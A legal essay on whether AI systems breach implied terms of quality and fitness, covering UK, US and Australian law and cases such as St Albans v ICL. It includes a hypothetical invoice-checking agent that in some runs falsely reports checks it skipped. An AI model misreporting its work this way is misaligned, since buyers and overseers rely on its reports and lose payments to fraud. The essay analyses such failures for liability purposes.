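# When a working AI system is still defective under fitness for purpose law

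## What the law promises a buyer about quality and fitness

A business that sells something usually promises more than its contract states. If a shop sells a kettle that will not boil water, the buyer has a claim, even though nobody mentioned boiling. Lawyers call such a promise an implied term, because the law reads it into the contract. The two implied terms that matter most to a buyer concern the general quality of the goods and their fitness for the particular use the buyer had in mind. English judges worked out both in nineteenth-century disputes between merchants, and courts have applied them to computer systems and software since the 1980s. Artificial intelligence now raises the question of whether a seller breaks these promises when a system runs, answers and completes its tasks, yet pursues an aim the buyer never wanted, uses means the buyer would forbid, or fails by chance in some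 share of its runs.

*Implied Terms in Computer Contracts*, by the English barristers Douglas and Pilling (2001), describes two ways that terms of this kind get into a contract. A court may add a term to a particular contract, but only if the term is reasonable, clear, consistent with what the parties wrote, and so obviously necessary that the deal would not work without it. Other terms apply to every contract of a given type because Parliament or a long line of judges has decided that anyone who makes such a contract takes on the obligation. The promises of quality and fitness apply in the second way, so a buyer does not need to show that the seller ever thought about them.

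### The two promises

The *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, which governs sales in the United Kingdom, implies no term about quality or fitness except in certain cases. The exceptions in section 14 cover most commercial sales. Under section 14(2), anyone who sells goods in the course of a business must supply goods of satisfactory quality. Under section 14(2A), goods are satisfactory if they "meet the standard that a reasonable person would regard as satisfactory", given any description of them, the price where relevant, and all other relevant circumstances. Section 14(2B) gives a non-exhaustive list of aspects of quality that may count: "fitness for all the purposes" for which such goods are commonly supplied, appearance and finish, freedom from minor defects, safety, and durability. The seller is not liable under this term for a defect that was specifically pointed out to the buyer before the contract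 or, where the buyer examined the goods, for one that the examination ought to have revealed.

Section 14 now applies to business buyers. Consumers have parallel rights under the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, which has separate rules for digital content, meaning data produced and supplied in digital form. Section 34 of that Act applies nearly the same test of satisfactory quality to digital content, but leaves out appearance and finish. The test also considers public statements by the trader or producer about specific characteristics of the product, including advertising.

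In American law, the same two promises appear in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that almost every state has enacted for sales of goods. Under Section 2-314, as given in the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* (2014), a merchant who deals in goods of the kind sold must supply merchantable goods. They must at least pass without objection in the trade, match any promises on the label, and be "fit for the ordinary purposes for which such goods are used".

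Fitness for a particular purpose depends on the dealings between the individual buyer and seller. The British rule, in section 14(3), applies where the buyer makes a particular purpose known to the seller, "expressly or by implication". The goods must then be reasonably fit for that purpose, whether or not it is a common one, unless the buyer did not rely on the seller's skill or judgment, or it was unreasonable to do so. Section 2-315 of the American code is similar, but the seller need only have had "reason to know" of the buyer's purpose and reliance. The official comment, which the D.C. Council (1963) prints beneath the section, gives the example of shoes. People generally buy them to walk on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer has chosen a pair for climbing mountains. The comment adds that a buyer who insists on a particular brand is not relying on the seller and so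 gets no promise of fitness, but the buyer may well get one if the seller recommended the brand for the job.

Both promises can apply to the same facts. *Sale and Supply of Goods* (1987), a report by the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, observes that when an article has only one obvious use, a seller can infer the buyer's purpose without being told. But the promises cover different problems. Estates Gazette reports a Court of Appeal case about boilers in flats in which the judges treated section 14(2) as the rule for goods that are unsatisfactory in themselves, given their predictable use, and section 14(3) as the rule for goods that are unsuitable in the buyer's particular circumstances. The complaint was about the flats' energy ratings, which depended on the flats as well as the boilers.

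In Britain, the *Sale of Goods Act 1893* required goods to be of "merchantable quality" but did not define the phrase. Some judges asked whether a buyer who knew of the hidden defects would still have paid the full price. Others asked only whether the goods were of use for some purpose that goods of that description normally serve, a lenient test that cloth unfit for dresses passed because it had industrial uses. In 1973 Parliament adopted a definition based on use. Under the *Sale of Goods Act 1979* as first enacted, goods were merchantable if they were as fit for their common purposes as a buyer could reasonably expect. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission thought it "quite inappropriate" to ask whether a custom-built computer was merchantable, and said a test based on use worked badly for a new car that drove well but had an oil stain on the carpet. A minister told Parliament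 in 1988 that the government accepted their proposals, and the *Sale and Supply of Goods Act 1994* replaced "merchantable" with "satisfactory" from January 1995, though American law kept the older word.

Another of their criticisms is that if the standard depends on what buyers can reasonably expect, and carmakers generally deliver new cars with small faults, then small faults may cease to be a breach, and the legal standard falls as the trade gets worse. The 1994 wording does not clearly fix this, because what a reasonable person considers "satisfactory" also depends on what the market offers. A seller of AI could argue that everyone knows these systems make mistakes. That argument is stronger for some mistakes than for others, because a buyer who expects a system to misread a figure occasionally does not necessarily expect it to report falsely on the work it has done.

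### Strict liability and reasonable care

A seller can break either promise without being careless. The law lecturer Hedley (1996) points out in *Fitness for the buyer's peculiar purpose* that the goods need only be reasonably fit, not perfect, but the seller's duty to meet that standard is absolute. In the classic case, *Frost v Aylesbury Dairy Co* (1905), a dairy sold milk infected with typhoid and the buyer's wife died. It was no defence that the dairy had taken all reasonable care to prevent infection.

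This strictness extends to latent defects, meaning those present at supply that a reasonable examination would not reveal. The leading discussion is in the House of Lords' *Henry Kendall & Sons v William Lillico & Sons Ltd* (1968). In 1960 a game farm lost a large number of young pheasants to aflatoxin, a poison that mould had left in the Brazilian groundnuts in their feed. Nobody at the time had reason to suspect it. Lord Reid reasoned that a court must use some knowledge gained after the sale, since otherwise no latent defect could make goods unmerchantable. But he also counted later knowledge that helped the sellers. By the time of the trial the trade had learned that cattle could safely eat small amounts of the contaminated meal, and on that basis the meal was merchantable. The sellers still lost on the promise of fitness, because they knew what kind of feed their buyers meant to make.

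Lord Wilberforce, in a roof-tile case that the legal research company Alexi quotes, accepted that this rule makes the supplier an insurer against defects it could neither prevent nor know about. The rule is justified partly because a seller who pays can usually claim from its own supplier. In the pheasant case, the feed maker paid the farm £3,000 and claimed against the firms that had sold it the ingredients, which then claimed against the importers. An AI product often has a similar supply chain, in which one company trains the model and another builds the product on it and sells it to the user.

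American law is also strict. According to the official comment on merchantability, also printed by the D.C. Council, the buyer must show that the goods were not merchantable and that this caused the loss. Evidence that the seller took care is relevant only to whether the goods were merchantable.

A seller may escape liability when goods fail because of a peculiarity on the buyer's side. In *Slater v Finning* (1996), the owners of a fishing vessel relied on a supplier to choose a new camshaft for the engine. It failed, and so did two replacements. The owners sold the vessel and the engine separately, and each worked well in its new setting, so the trouble seemed to come from some unexplained peculiarity of the original combination. The House of Lords held the supplier not liable. Hedley considers the result just but hard to reconcile with the statute, and sees it as close to a defence for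 sellers who could not have known of the problem. On Hedley's reading, the defence covers only oddities in the buyer or the buyer's property. By analogy, it might help the seller of an AI system that failed because of an oddity in the buyer's own records, but it would be of little use where the fault came from how the developer trained the model.

In a contract for services, by contrast, a business must use "reasonable care and skill" under section 13 of the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982, which Douglas and Pilling quote. A breach of that duty is equivalent to negligence. If bookkeepers work as carefully as competent bookkeepers do but miss a clever forgery, they have not breached the duty. A seller of goods that failed in the same way would be judged on the goods, however careful it had been. The buyer's protection therefore depends heavily on whether software counts as goods, which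 is disputed in a separate line of cases.

### What a buyer can recover

In England, Wales and Northern Ireland both promises are "conditions", which means that a buyer can respond to a breach by rejecting the goods, ending the contract and recovering the price. Breach of a lesser term, which English lawyers call a "warranty", leads only to damages. (American lawyers use "warranty" for any promise about the goods.) A buyer who keeps the goods beyond a reasonable time loses the right to reject them and can claim only damages. Since 1995, a business buyer also cannot reject goods over a breach so slight that rejection would be unreasonable.

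Damages start with the difference in value between what the seller promised and what the buyer got, but they can far exceed the price. The game farm, for example, claimed for its dead birds rather than the price of the feed. Section 2-714 of the American code takes the difference in value as its usual measure and, in a proper case, adds the losses that followed from the breach. An exclusion clause, a contract term that removes or limits the supplier's liability, may reduce all of these damages.

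### AI that does not work and AI that does

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, applied the two American warranties to AI. They argued that many AI products on the market did not work. From a database of more than 800 incidents, they selected 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted the failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and failures of communication such as inflated sales claims. One example was Michigan's MiDAS system, which wrongly flagged about 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. They wrote that AI that does not function will breach both warranties. This is slightly too broad, since the fitness warranty protects only a buyer who relied on the seller. They also underestimated compensation, which they put at roughly the value of the sale. But their basic argument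 is sound for a product that cannot do its job.

They published in June 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, and were much less concerned that AI might work well but pursue the wrong goal, a worry they called "extremely premature". The harder legal question is about systems that do this.

An invented example illustrates the difference. A firm receives 4,000 supplier invoices a month and wants to process them with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in steps using other software. For each invoice, the agent has to find the matching purchase order, confirm that the goods arrived, compare the supplier's bank details with the firm's records, approve or refuse payment, and write a short report of its checks. The firm explains all this to a seller and buys the agent the seller recommends.

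The agent might not run at all, because it crashes or cannot connect to the accounts software. It might run but be inaccurate, making every check but reading £1,800 as £1,300. Lawyers have familiar ways of arguing about both failures, even if they disagree about how much inaccuracy a buyer must accept. Or the agent might run well but pursue the wrong goal. It reads invoices correctly, finishes on time and writes clear reports, but in a small share of runs it reports checks that it never made.

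AI researchers would call this agent misaligned, meaning that it operates competently but pursues aims, or uses means, that its maker or user did not want. The term does not imply malice. Developers train modern AI systems partly by rewarding results, rather than writing out the systems' aims line by line. If the training rewarded reports that looked complete, this agent may have learned to produce them, which nearly always involves making the checks but occasionally does not. Misalignment can be hard to distinguish from plain inaccuracy, since one skipped check might be a slip. This agent's case is different because it was able to make the check, skipped it, and reported that it had made it.

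The fault appears only in some runs because the agent's output is stochastic, meaning partly random. Most such agents are built on a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text. The software then usually picks a fragment at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time even if nothing has changed. One successful run is therefore little evidence of how often the system fails.

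This matters for the acceptance tests, the trial runs that the firm carries out before it starts using the agent. Suppose each run has an independent 1 in 200 chance that the agent reports a check it skipped. A test on 100 invoices would then have about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of including no such run. The firm would need to test nearly 600 invoices to have a 95% chance of including even one. It could still miss the fault, because most invoices are genuine. With a genuine invoice, the skipped check would have found nothing and the payment goes to the right supplier, so the firm could discover the false report only by comparing it with a log of the agent's actions.

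In live use, the same rate produces about twenty false reports a month. If one of them concerns a forged invoice with a fraudster's bank details, the firm loses the payment. If the strict promises apply to the sale, the seller cannot escape liability by proving that it tested the agent carefully. It would have to argue that an agent that makes 199 of every 200 checks it reports is of satisfactory quality and reasonably fit for a buyer who wanted those checks made.

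## St Albans v ICL and whether software counts as goods

The strict promises of quality and fitness in the sale statutes apply to goods, and it is far from obvious that a firm subscribing to an AI agent has bought goods. English lawyers usually begin with the Court of Appeal's decision in *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Limited* (1996). The case is also relevant to AI because the program finished its task on time, without crashing, and displayed a believable but wrong number.

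### The miscount

In 1988 Parliament was replacing domestic rates, a property tax, with the community charge, a tax on each adult soon known as the poll tax. Every council needed a register of who had to pay. St Albans invited several suppliers to tender for a computer system and chose International Computers Limited (ICL), which was still developing the program it offered, COMCIS. *Caveat Vendor?* (White, 1997) dates the first delivery to 30 October 1989. Three days later the government told councils to report the number of chargepayers in their area by 8 December. At a meeting on 29 November, ICL's project manager assured the council that it could read the figure, excluding students, from a screen in the system.

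Staff ran the count over the first weekend of December and took the figure on Monday the 4th. The screen showed 97,384.7 when the correct figure was 94,418.7, so the program had overstated the population by 2,966, or about 3%. ICL had written a newer release to produce these statistics, but it never reached the council, for reasons nobody could establish. ICL installed the following release that Monday, after staff had taken the figure.

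The error cost the council money in two ways. A council set the charge by dividing the money it needed among the people who had to pay. St Albans divided by too large a number, so it set the charge too low and collected £484,000 less than it should have in 1990/91. The inflated number also affected payments between the council and other public bodies. Hertfordshire County Council's precept, the sum it demanded from St Albans, was £1,795,000 too high. St Albans also lost £14,000 of government grant. Two other payments changed in its favour, by £259,000 and £865,000, which left a net cost of £685,000. After a ten-day trial, Mr Justice Scott Baker awarded the council both sums with interest, £1,314,846 in all.

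The Court of Appeal let the council keep the £685,000 but not the £484,000. Lord Justice Nourse, who gave the main judgment, compared the council to a trustee looking after money for the local chargepayers. The £685,000 had gone to outsiders who would not return it, so the council had to charge its residents more the next year, and they bore the loss. They should also have paid the £484,000 in 1990/91, but the charge was set too low, so they paid it in 1991/92 instead. If ICL had paid it too, the residents would have avoided a tax they owed. The council therefore recovered only a year's interest on that sum.

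An AI buyer's losses could divide in the same way. If the invoice agent in the earlier example lets a forged invoice through, the firm loses the money it pays the fraudster. If a billing agent undercharges customers and the firm collects the rest a year later, it loses only the use of that money for the year.

ICL also argued that the council should have caught the mistake. On 9 February 1990 a fresh scan produced a total of 94,757. A council employee suspected an error and telephoned ICL. An ICL employee agreed that the figures looked wrong, but told a meeting six days later that a coming release would fix the problem. Nourse held that the council was entitled to act on that assurance. When a printout on 26 February again disagreed with the December return, the trial judge found that the council had no practical choice but to carry on, and the appeal judges accepted this. Nothing in December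 had put the council on notice that it needed to rerun the count.

So a buyer does not lose its claim merely because a second run would have exposed the fault. How much this helps the buyer of an AI system depends on what the supplier told it. ICL's project manager had assured St Albans that the screen was reliable, whereas chatbot suppliers commonly warn users to check the answers. A buyer who ignored such a warning would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to check. But a general warning about mistakes is weaker notice than a specific sign of trouble, especially where the fault is a false report rather than a misread figure.

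### The written promise and "bugs and all"

ICL lost on the written terms of its contract. The council's invitation to tender, which became part of the contract, asked suppliers for a "firm commitment" that their system would meet every legal requirement for registering people and collecting the charge. Scott Baker concluded that ICL had to supply software that would keep a reliable database of names, count them accurately, and retrieve and display the result. COMCIS gave the wrong count, so ICL was in breach.

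The duty to report the population came from a 1989 Act that amended the original 1988 one, and on appeal ICL argued that it had only undertaken to meet requirements under the original. Nourse thought this far too narrow. The council had asked for a firm commitment because Parliament had not finished making the rules.

ICL's barrister also argued that, unless ICL had been negligent, the council had agreed to take the software "bugs and all", because both sides knew that the system would remain in development until the end of February 1990, when the council had to set the charge. The argument relied on *Saphena Computing v Allied Collection Agencies*, an earlier Court of Appeal case about programs for a debt-collection agency. The parties had ended their relationship while the supplier was still correcting the programs, and the court did not treat the remaining faults as a breach. Lord Justice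 Staughton reasoned that a supplier does not hand over software once and for all. The supplier will have to test and modify it, and has, in the words Douglas and Pilling quote, "both the right and a duty to do so".

Nourse held that the written commitment was enough to defeat the argument. Even without it, he said, a buyer who knows that a system is unfinished does not agree to software that cannot do the job expected of it at that stage. By early December the job was to count people, because the government's deadline was days away. Under *Saphena*, a supplier has time to finish, and the buyer must tolerate some problems in the meantime. In *Anglo Group v Winther Brown* (2000), Judge Toulmin went as far as to say that a customer must accept reasonable solutions to problems where possible. Douglas and Pilling doubt that his detailed list of customers' duties will last, and note that he hardly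 used it to decide the case, but they find the general duty to work together uncontroversial.

AI suppliers can make a version of ICL's argument. They replace their models every few months, so a model is always in development, and some label new features as previews. Nourse's answer still applies fairly well, since a court can ask what the system was supposed to do on the day it failed. For example, an agent that a seller recommends for checking invoices is supposed to check them from the first day.

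*Saphena* fits AI less well. Staughton had in mind bugs that a supplier can find and remove. A developer may retrain the invoice agent and reduce the rate of false reports from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000, but it may never be able to say that a release is free of the fault. Time to fix the system is then less useful to both sides. The judge would have to decide what failure rate a buyer must accept, which neither *Saphena* nor *St Albans* required.

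### The disc and the program

Since the written term settled liability, the judges did not need to decide whether the law would have implied a term. One of them, Sir Iain Glidewell, gave his opinion anyway. Lawyers call such remarks obiter, and later judges may follow them but do not have to.

Glidewell began with the definition of goods in the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, which covers "all personal chattels other than things in action and money". A chattel is roughly a movable physical thing, and a thing in action is a right that a person can enforce only by suing, such as a debt. A disc is clearly a chattel, but in Glidewell's view a program is a set of intangible instructions and clearly is not. ICL's barrister concluded that if a supplier sells a sound disc with a defective program on it, there is nothing wrong with the goods.

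Glidewell disagreed, using the example of a car repair manual with a serious mistake in it. Anyone who follows the instructions will damage the engine. The instructions are part of the manual, so the mistake makes the manual itself defective. He saw no logical reason to treat a disc differently, so a supplier who sells or hires out a disc with a defective program on it has broken the statutory promises of quality and fitness.

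This did not help St Albans, which never received a disc. ICL kept ownership of the program and gave the council a licence to use it. For many releases, an ICL employee took a disc to the council's offices and copied the program onto the computer there. Glidewell concluded that ICL had probably transferred no goods, so the statutes implied no terms into the contract.

Glidewell then turned to the common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case. Judges had already extended the promises of quality and fitness from sales to other kinds of contract. A court can add a term only if the parties must have intended it as something that went without saying. It is not enough that reasonable parties would have agreed to the term if someone had suggested it. Glidewell thought that a term requiring fitness passes this test when the contract is to put a program into a computer so that the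 computer can perform specified functions. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the program must be "reasonably capable of achieving the intended purpose". Nourse agreed on this point for the reasons Glidewell gave, and Lord Justice Hirst agreed with Nourse.

This implied term is valuable to a buyer because it sets a standard for the program itself, so ICL would have breached it however carefully its staff had worked. But a contrary term in the contract can displace it. ICL's tender told St Albans to "satisfy themselves that the equipment and programs are fit" for their purpose, which looks very much like an attempt to do that. Glidewell found ICL in breach of the implied term without discussing that sentence, so his opinion gives little guidance on how clear a contrary term has to be.

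Douglas and Pilling argue that the main difference between the common-law term and the statutory terms is that excluding the former depends only on the wording of the contract, whereas an exclusion of the latter must also be reasonable. This is overstated where the supplier uses its own standard terms. The Court of Appeal applied a reasonableness test to ICL's £100,000 cap on liability, and the cap failed even though ICL had breached neither statutory term.

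The distinction between disc and program has the odd result that a council that bought a defective program on disc would have statutory rights, while a council running a copy of the same program installed by an engineer would not. At the trial Scott Baker had said in passing that he would probably treat software as goods, because otherwise no statutory rules would protect the recipient. In the 1996 Scottish case *Beta Computers v Adobe Systems*, Lord Penrose took a third view and treated the supply of packaged software as its own type of contract.

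White set out the rule of thumb that practising lawyers used in 1997, which treated software as goods if it came on a disc or was sold with hardware, and as a service if it was written to order. White acknowledged that the rule did not cover software sold over the internet. That gap was minor at the time, but nearly all AI now falls into it.

### Software without a disc

The question is easy when the buyer gets a complete machine. In *Toby Constructions v Computa Bar* (1983), a New South Wales case, Justice Rogers held that a computer sold together with its programs was goods, and deliberately left open whether programs alone would be. Glidewell thought the decision clearly correct. By the same reasoning, a warehouse robot is goods, and if the model that controls it drives it into shelves, the robot is defective and the buyer doesn't need to treat the model separately from the hardware.

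American courts had already gone further. In *Advent Systems v Unisys* (1991), a British company had agreed to supply document-management software and hardware for Unisys to sell in the United States. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that the software was goods under the Uniform Commercial Code, which defines goods as things that are movable when the parties identify them to the contract. The court compared a program to an orchestral performance, which is not goods but becomes merchandise when recorded on a compact disc, and to a lecture published as a book. It also considered the practical benefits of applying a uniform set of rules to software, including rules on warranties. Glidewell knew of the case only through an article by the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, who described it as resting on policy arguments.

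Most software contracts include some services, such as installation, training and support. American courts usually apply the predominant-purpose test to these contracts, and often trace it to *Bonebrake v Cox* (1974), a dispute about bowling equipment that the seller had agreed to install. The court asks whether the contract is mainly for goods or mainly for services. It looks at the wording of the contract, the nature of the supplier's business, and how much of the price is for each part. If goods predominate, the code's warranties apply. In *Advent*, the court found that goods predominated even though the supplier had promised substantial services. But in *Data Processing Services v L.H. Smith Oil* (1986), an Indiana court held that a company which wrote a program to order was selling its knowledge and skill, much as a lawyer does.

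The test gives fairly predictable results for a packaged program that the customer installs. It works less well for a hosted service, where the supplier runs the software on its own computers and the customer only sends requests and receives answers. Nothing movable changes hands, except perhaps the text of the answer, and the customer pays for access over a period of time, so a seller of AI has a good argument that this is a service. The buyer's best reply is that nobody at the supplier works on individual requests. The customer is paying for what finished software does, and in that respect is closer to the buyer of a packaged program than to the oil company in Indiana. Amendments to the code that its sponsors approved in 2022, and which many states have since adopted, write a version of the predominant-purpose test into the statute for "hybrid transactions", but the deal must still include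 some goods.

In *Computer Associates v Software Incubator*, the English courts had to decide whether software delivered electronically, with no disc, was "goods". Software Incubator was an agent that found customers for Computer Associates' software. When Computer Associates ended the arrangement, the agent claimed compensation under regulations that protect agents who sell goods. The case did not concern the software's quality or fitness. A High Court judge held in 2016 that the software was goods and awarded £475,000, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2018. The appeal judges recognised that the distinction between tangible and intangible software seemed artificial now that hardly anyone bought discs, but they thought earlier cases, including *St Albans*, had established it too firmly for them to abandon it.

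The regulations came from a European directive, so the Supreme Court referred the question to the EU Court of Justice, which answered in September 2021 in case C-410/19. It held that goods are products that have a monetary value and can be the subject of a commercial transaction, and that software meets this description whatever medium carries it. It also held that a sale requires a transfer of ownership, and that a customer who pays a fee for a copy it may use forever has in substance become the owner of that copy. An electronic supply of software can therefore be a "sale of goods" if it comes with a perpetual licence.

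This ruling interprets a directive about commercial agents and does not change the meaning of "goods" in the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*. A British judge dealing with a defective download would still have to contend with the Court of Appeal's older reasoning. The ruling is still instructive because its logic would count some AI products as goods and exclude most. A company that pays once for a model, downloads it and may run it indefinitely looks like an owner. A subscriber doesn't, because they never receive a copy of the model and lose access when the subscription ends.

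Australia's parliament avoided much of this difficulty by including "computer software" in the definition of goods in the Australian Consumer Law. That definition was decisive in *ACCC v Valve* (2016), which the Australian competition regulator brought against the American company behind Steam, an online games store. Valve had told customers that they had no right to refunds for faulty games. One of its defences was that it sold subscriptions to a service, not goods. Justice Edelman held that Valve had supplied software, whatever else came with it, because customers downloaded the games to their own computers and could play many of them offline. Valve later paid a A$3 million penalty, and its appeal failed in 2017. By contrast, in *Gammasonics v Comrad* (2010), a New South Wales judge applied an older state sale statute that lacked the words "computer software" and held that downloaded software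 for a medical practice was not goods.

Edelman also distinguished programs, which give a computer instructions, from data such as music and images. A seller of AI might argue that a language model is data because it consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. That argument is probably weak, because the weights do nothing until a program runs them, and suppliers provide the two together, as Valve provided its programs together with the pictures and sound. Chatbot users face a harder obstacle, because they don't have the software on their own machines as Valve's customers did. But even if a hosted model is a service, Australian consumers have more than a right to reasonable care. Section 61 of the Australian Consumer Law requires services to be reasonably fit for a purpose that the customer has made known, and many small business purchases qualify.

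### AI subscriptions

In Britain, Parliament dealt with the problem for consumers in the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, which gives digital content its own rules whether or not it comes on a disc. These rules include promises of satisfactory quality and fitness for a particular purpose, and are as strict as the rules for goods. However, a consumer's main remedies are repair, replacement and a price reduction, with no general right to reject. The rules plainly cover a model that a consumer buys and downloads.

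Section 39 is probably the relevant provision for a chatbot. Parliament drafted it for contracts, such as those for online games, that give the consumer continuing access to a "processing facility", through which a trader receives digital content from the consumer and sends digital content back. The promises of quality and fitness apply to what the trader sends on each occasion. A paid chatbot works in much the same way, since the user sends a question and the supplier's computers return an answer. If section 39 applies, each answer must be satisfactory in its own right, and a supplier could not defend a bad one by showing that its other answers were good. Whether an answer is satisfactory would still depend on what a reasonable person expects of a chatbot at that price.

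The supplier would reply that it provides a service. For services the Act requires only reasonable care and skill, and a careful developer can satisfy that even if its model sometimes gives a terrible answer. The Act's definition of digital content favours the consumer, because the answer is data that the supplier produces and supplies in digital form. But the same is true of a report that an accountant sends by email, and nobody thinks Parliament meant to make accountants strictly liable for such reports. A court would have to decide how much it matters that the accountant exercises judgment for the client, while no person does so when a chatbot answers.

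Business buyers must rely on Glidewell's common-law term, which was designed for a program that goes into the customer's computer. A hosted model is never installed there. But the term seems to rest on both parties' intention that the program would perform specified functions, not on where it was installed. The customer of a hosted invoice agent has the same expectation as St Albans had, and it is hard to see why the location of the computer should affect whether the term is implied. The words "specified functions" are more of a problem. They suit an agent offered for checking invoices much better than a general-purpose model, whose supplier may know nothing about what the customer intends to do with it.

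A federal court in California has now considered whether an AI subscription falls outside these categories. Anthropic sells access to its AI model Claude through monthly plans. The Pro plan costs $17 to $20 a month, and Anthropic promised "5x" and "20x more usage than Pro" on its $100 and $200 Max plans. Karl Kahn sued Anthropic in June 2026. *Kahn v Anthropic PBC COMPLAINT* (2026), his original pleading, described Claude as a "generative AI agentic coding product" that Anthropic sells by subscription. Solomon Smith joined him in a later consolidated complaint.

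The plaintiffs complained about how much use they got. Max subscribers got five or twenty times as much use in each five-hour session, but Anthropic also set weekly limits that did not rise in proportion. The plaintiffs calculated that, for one Claude model, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times Pro's weekly allowance and the $200 plan gave six times. Kahn said that one fully used session on the $200 plan could consume 15% of a week's allowance.

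The plaintiffs relied partly on the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, a California statute against deceptive selling that applies to goods and services. The Act defines goods as tangible chattels, and services as work, labour and services, in both cases for personal rather than business use. Anthropic argued that a Max subscription was neither. In *Ferrington v McAfee* (2010), another judge of the same court had held that downloaded antivirus software was neither a good nor a service under the Act.

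Magistrate Judge Alex Tse of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in his *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss* of 6 November 2026 that Anthropic's argument fell short. He also found the advertising plausibly misleading. Customers pay by the month, so a reasonable customer could take "20x more usage" to mean twenty times more in a month. Anthropic had explained the session-based meaning, but on a page the judge described as "two hyperlinks away from the primary sales pages" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*).

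Constantin reports that the claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation will go ahead, but that Tse dismissed claims under two other California laws and a complaint that Anthropic had tightened limits partway through billing periods. Kahn's claim under the consumer statute failed for now because he had not shown that he used Claude for personal purposes, but Smith's survived. Tse allowed the plaintiffs to try again on the dismissed claims.

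The decision is of limited help here. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks only whether they add up to a claim. The statute covers services as well as goods, so an AI subscription can fall within it without being goods. The plaintiffs did not sue for breach of an implied warranty, and a subscriber who wanted the Uniform Commercial Code's warranty of merchantability would still have to show a transaction in goods. The surviving contract claim is closest to *St Albans*, because both cases concern a specific written statement about what the customer would get. A customer with such a statement may never need to argue about goods. St Albans, too, had an alternative claim for negligent misrepresentation, over the project manager's assurance about the screen, which succeeded at trial.

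Recent English guidance on AI liability does not resolve whether supplying software counts as a sale of goods. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for technology, published its final *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* in July 2026. The statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

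The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) concluded that existing English law can deal with most harm from AI and that Parliament need not create a special regime. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), it expects contract to remain the main way developers, the companies that build on their models, and business customers divide the risk. It defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and identified the features that cause legal uncertainty: the unpredictable relationship between input and output, the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its result, and the user's limited control. A contract can deal with this unpredictability directly, for example by stating how often an agent may fail and who pays when it does.

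According to the statement, as reported by SCL, strict liability (liability without fault) is generally unavailable, except in some cases under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers pay for injury and damage from defective products. On the statement's reading, the Act usually covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, and excludes pure software and most standalone AI services. The Law Commission is reviewing the rules.

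The 1987 Act protects people who may have no contract with the producer, and it has its own definitions, so this is not a ruling on contracts of sale. A seller who breaks an implied promise of quality or fitness is liable without fault, whatever the position under the Act. But the drafters' reasoning about physical products resembles Glidewell's about discs, and a supplier would cite it against a business customer who claimed that a hosted model was goods.

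### Four ways to supply a model

A supplier may install the same model on a machine that it sells, offer it as a paid download with a lasting licence, or host it as a chatbot. It may also provide an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's software send requests to the model on the supplier's computers. The table sets out the standard that probably applies to each of these when the contract has no clearer term. Most entries extend the cases and statutes by analogy, and those for hosted chatbots and APIs are the least certain.

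| Form of supply | Business buyer in England | Consumer in the UK | Buyer with consumer rights in Australia | Buyer in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed on a machine the buyer purchases | Satisfactory quality and fitness under the sale statute | The same promises, under the rules for goods | Strict guarantees of quality and fitness for goods | Merchantability, and fitness where the buyer relied on the seller |
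| Paid download with a lasting licence | Glidewell's common-law term: reasonably capable of the intended purpose | Satisfactory quality and fitness, as digital content | The guarantees for goods, because the definition includes software | Usually the same warranties as for an installed model |
| Hosted chatbot | Reasonable care and skill; the common-law term if the parties had a definite purpose in mind | Arguably the digital content promises for each answer; otherwise reasonable care and skill | Probably due care, plus fitness for a purpose the buyer made known | Probably a service: the contract's own promises and reasonable care |
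| API | As for a hosted chatbot, but a shared purpose is harder to prove | Few consumers buy this way; as for a hosted chatbot if they do | As for a hosted chatbot | As for a hosted chatbot |

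## Southwark v IBM, Kingsway Hall v Red Sky and whose purpose counts

Whether a buyer relies on Sir Iain Glidewell's common-law term or on section 14(3) of the Sale of Goods Act, a judge has to decide what the product was for, and the two sides rarely agree. The buyer describes what it hoped the system would achieve, while the supplier points to the specification. Two English judges reached opposite results on this question in Kingsway Hall v Red Sky and Southwark v IBM, decided about a year apart.

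### Southwark chose its own software

The London Borough of Southwark kept information about its residents and their homes on many separate systems, so the same person or address could appear several times. In 2006 it wanted a "master data management" system, a central index that would match these records and remove the duplicates. The council first talked to the software company SAP, but could not afford a complete system and went to IBM with more modest requirements. IBM supplied some consultancy, its own Websphere product, and Arcindex, a matching program made by another company, Orchard.

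IBM delivered both products by the end of April 2007, according to Out-Law's *London Borough of Southwark v IBM UK Ltd*, and the council's project manager called the installation "100% successful". But the council never provided the mapping specification it had promised, which IBM needed to tailor the software to the council's records. A new project manager arrived in June and criticised the search capacity, the user interface and the lack of an effective security function. The council closed the project on 3 August. It later sued for £717,061 and raised its claim to £2.5 million.

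Mr Justice Akenhead dismissed the claim in March 2011. Before the contract, a council team had read a user guide and a white paper on Arcindex and attended at least two detailed demonstrations. *Southwark Council loses £700k software claim against IBM* (Local Government Lawyer, 2011) quotes the judge's description of the team as "an intelligent one well versed in IT matters". Both sides' experts agreed that Arcindex worked as its manual described. Akenhead compared the council to someone who wants an off-road vehicle, reads the brochure for an ordinary car, and tells the salesman "that's what I want". The buyer can't complain later that the car is no good off the road.

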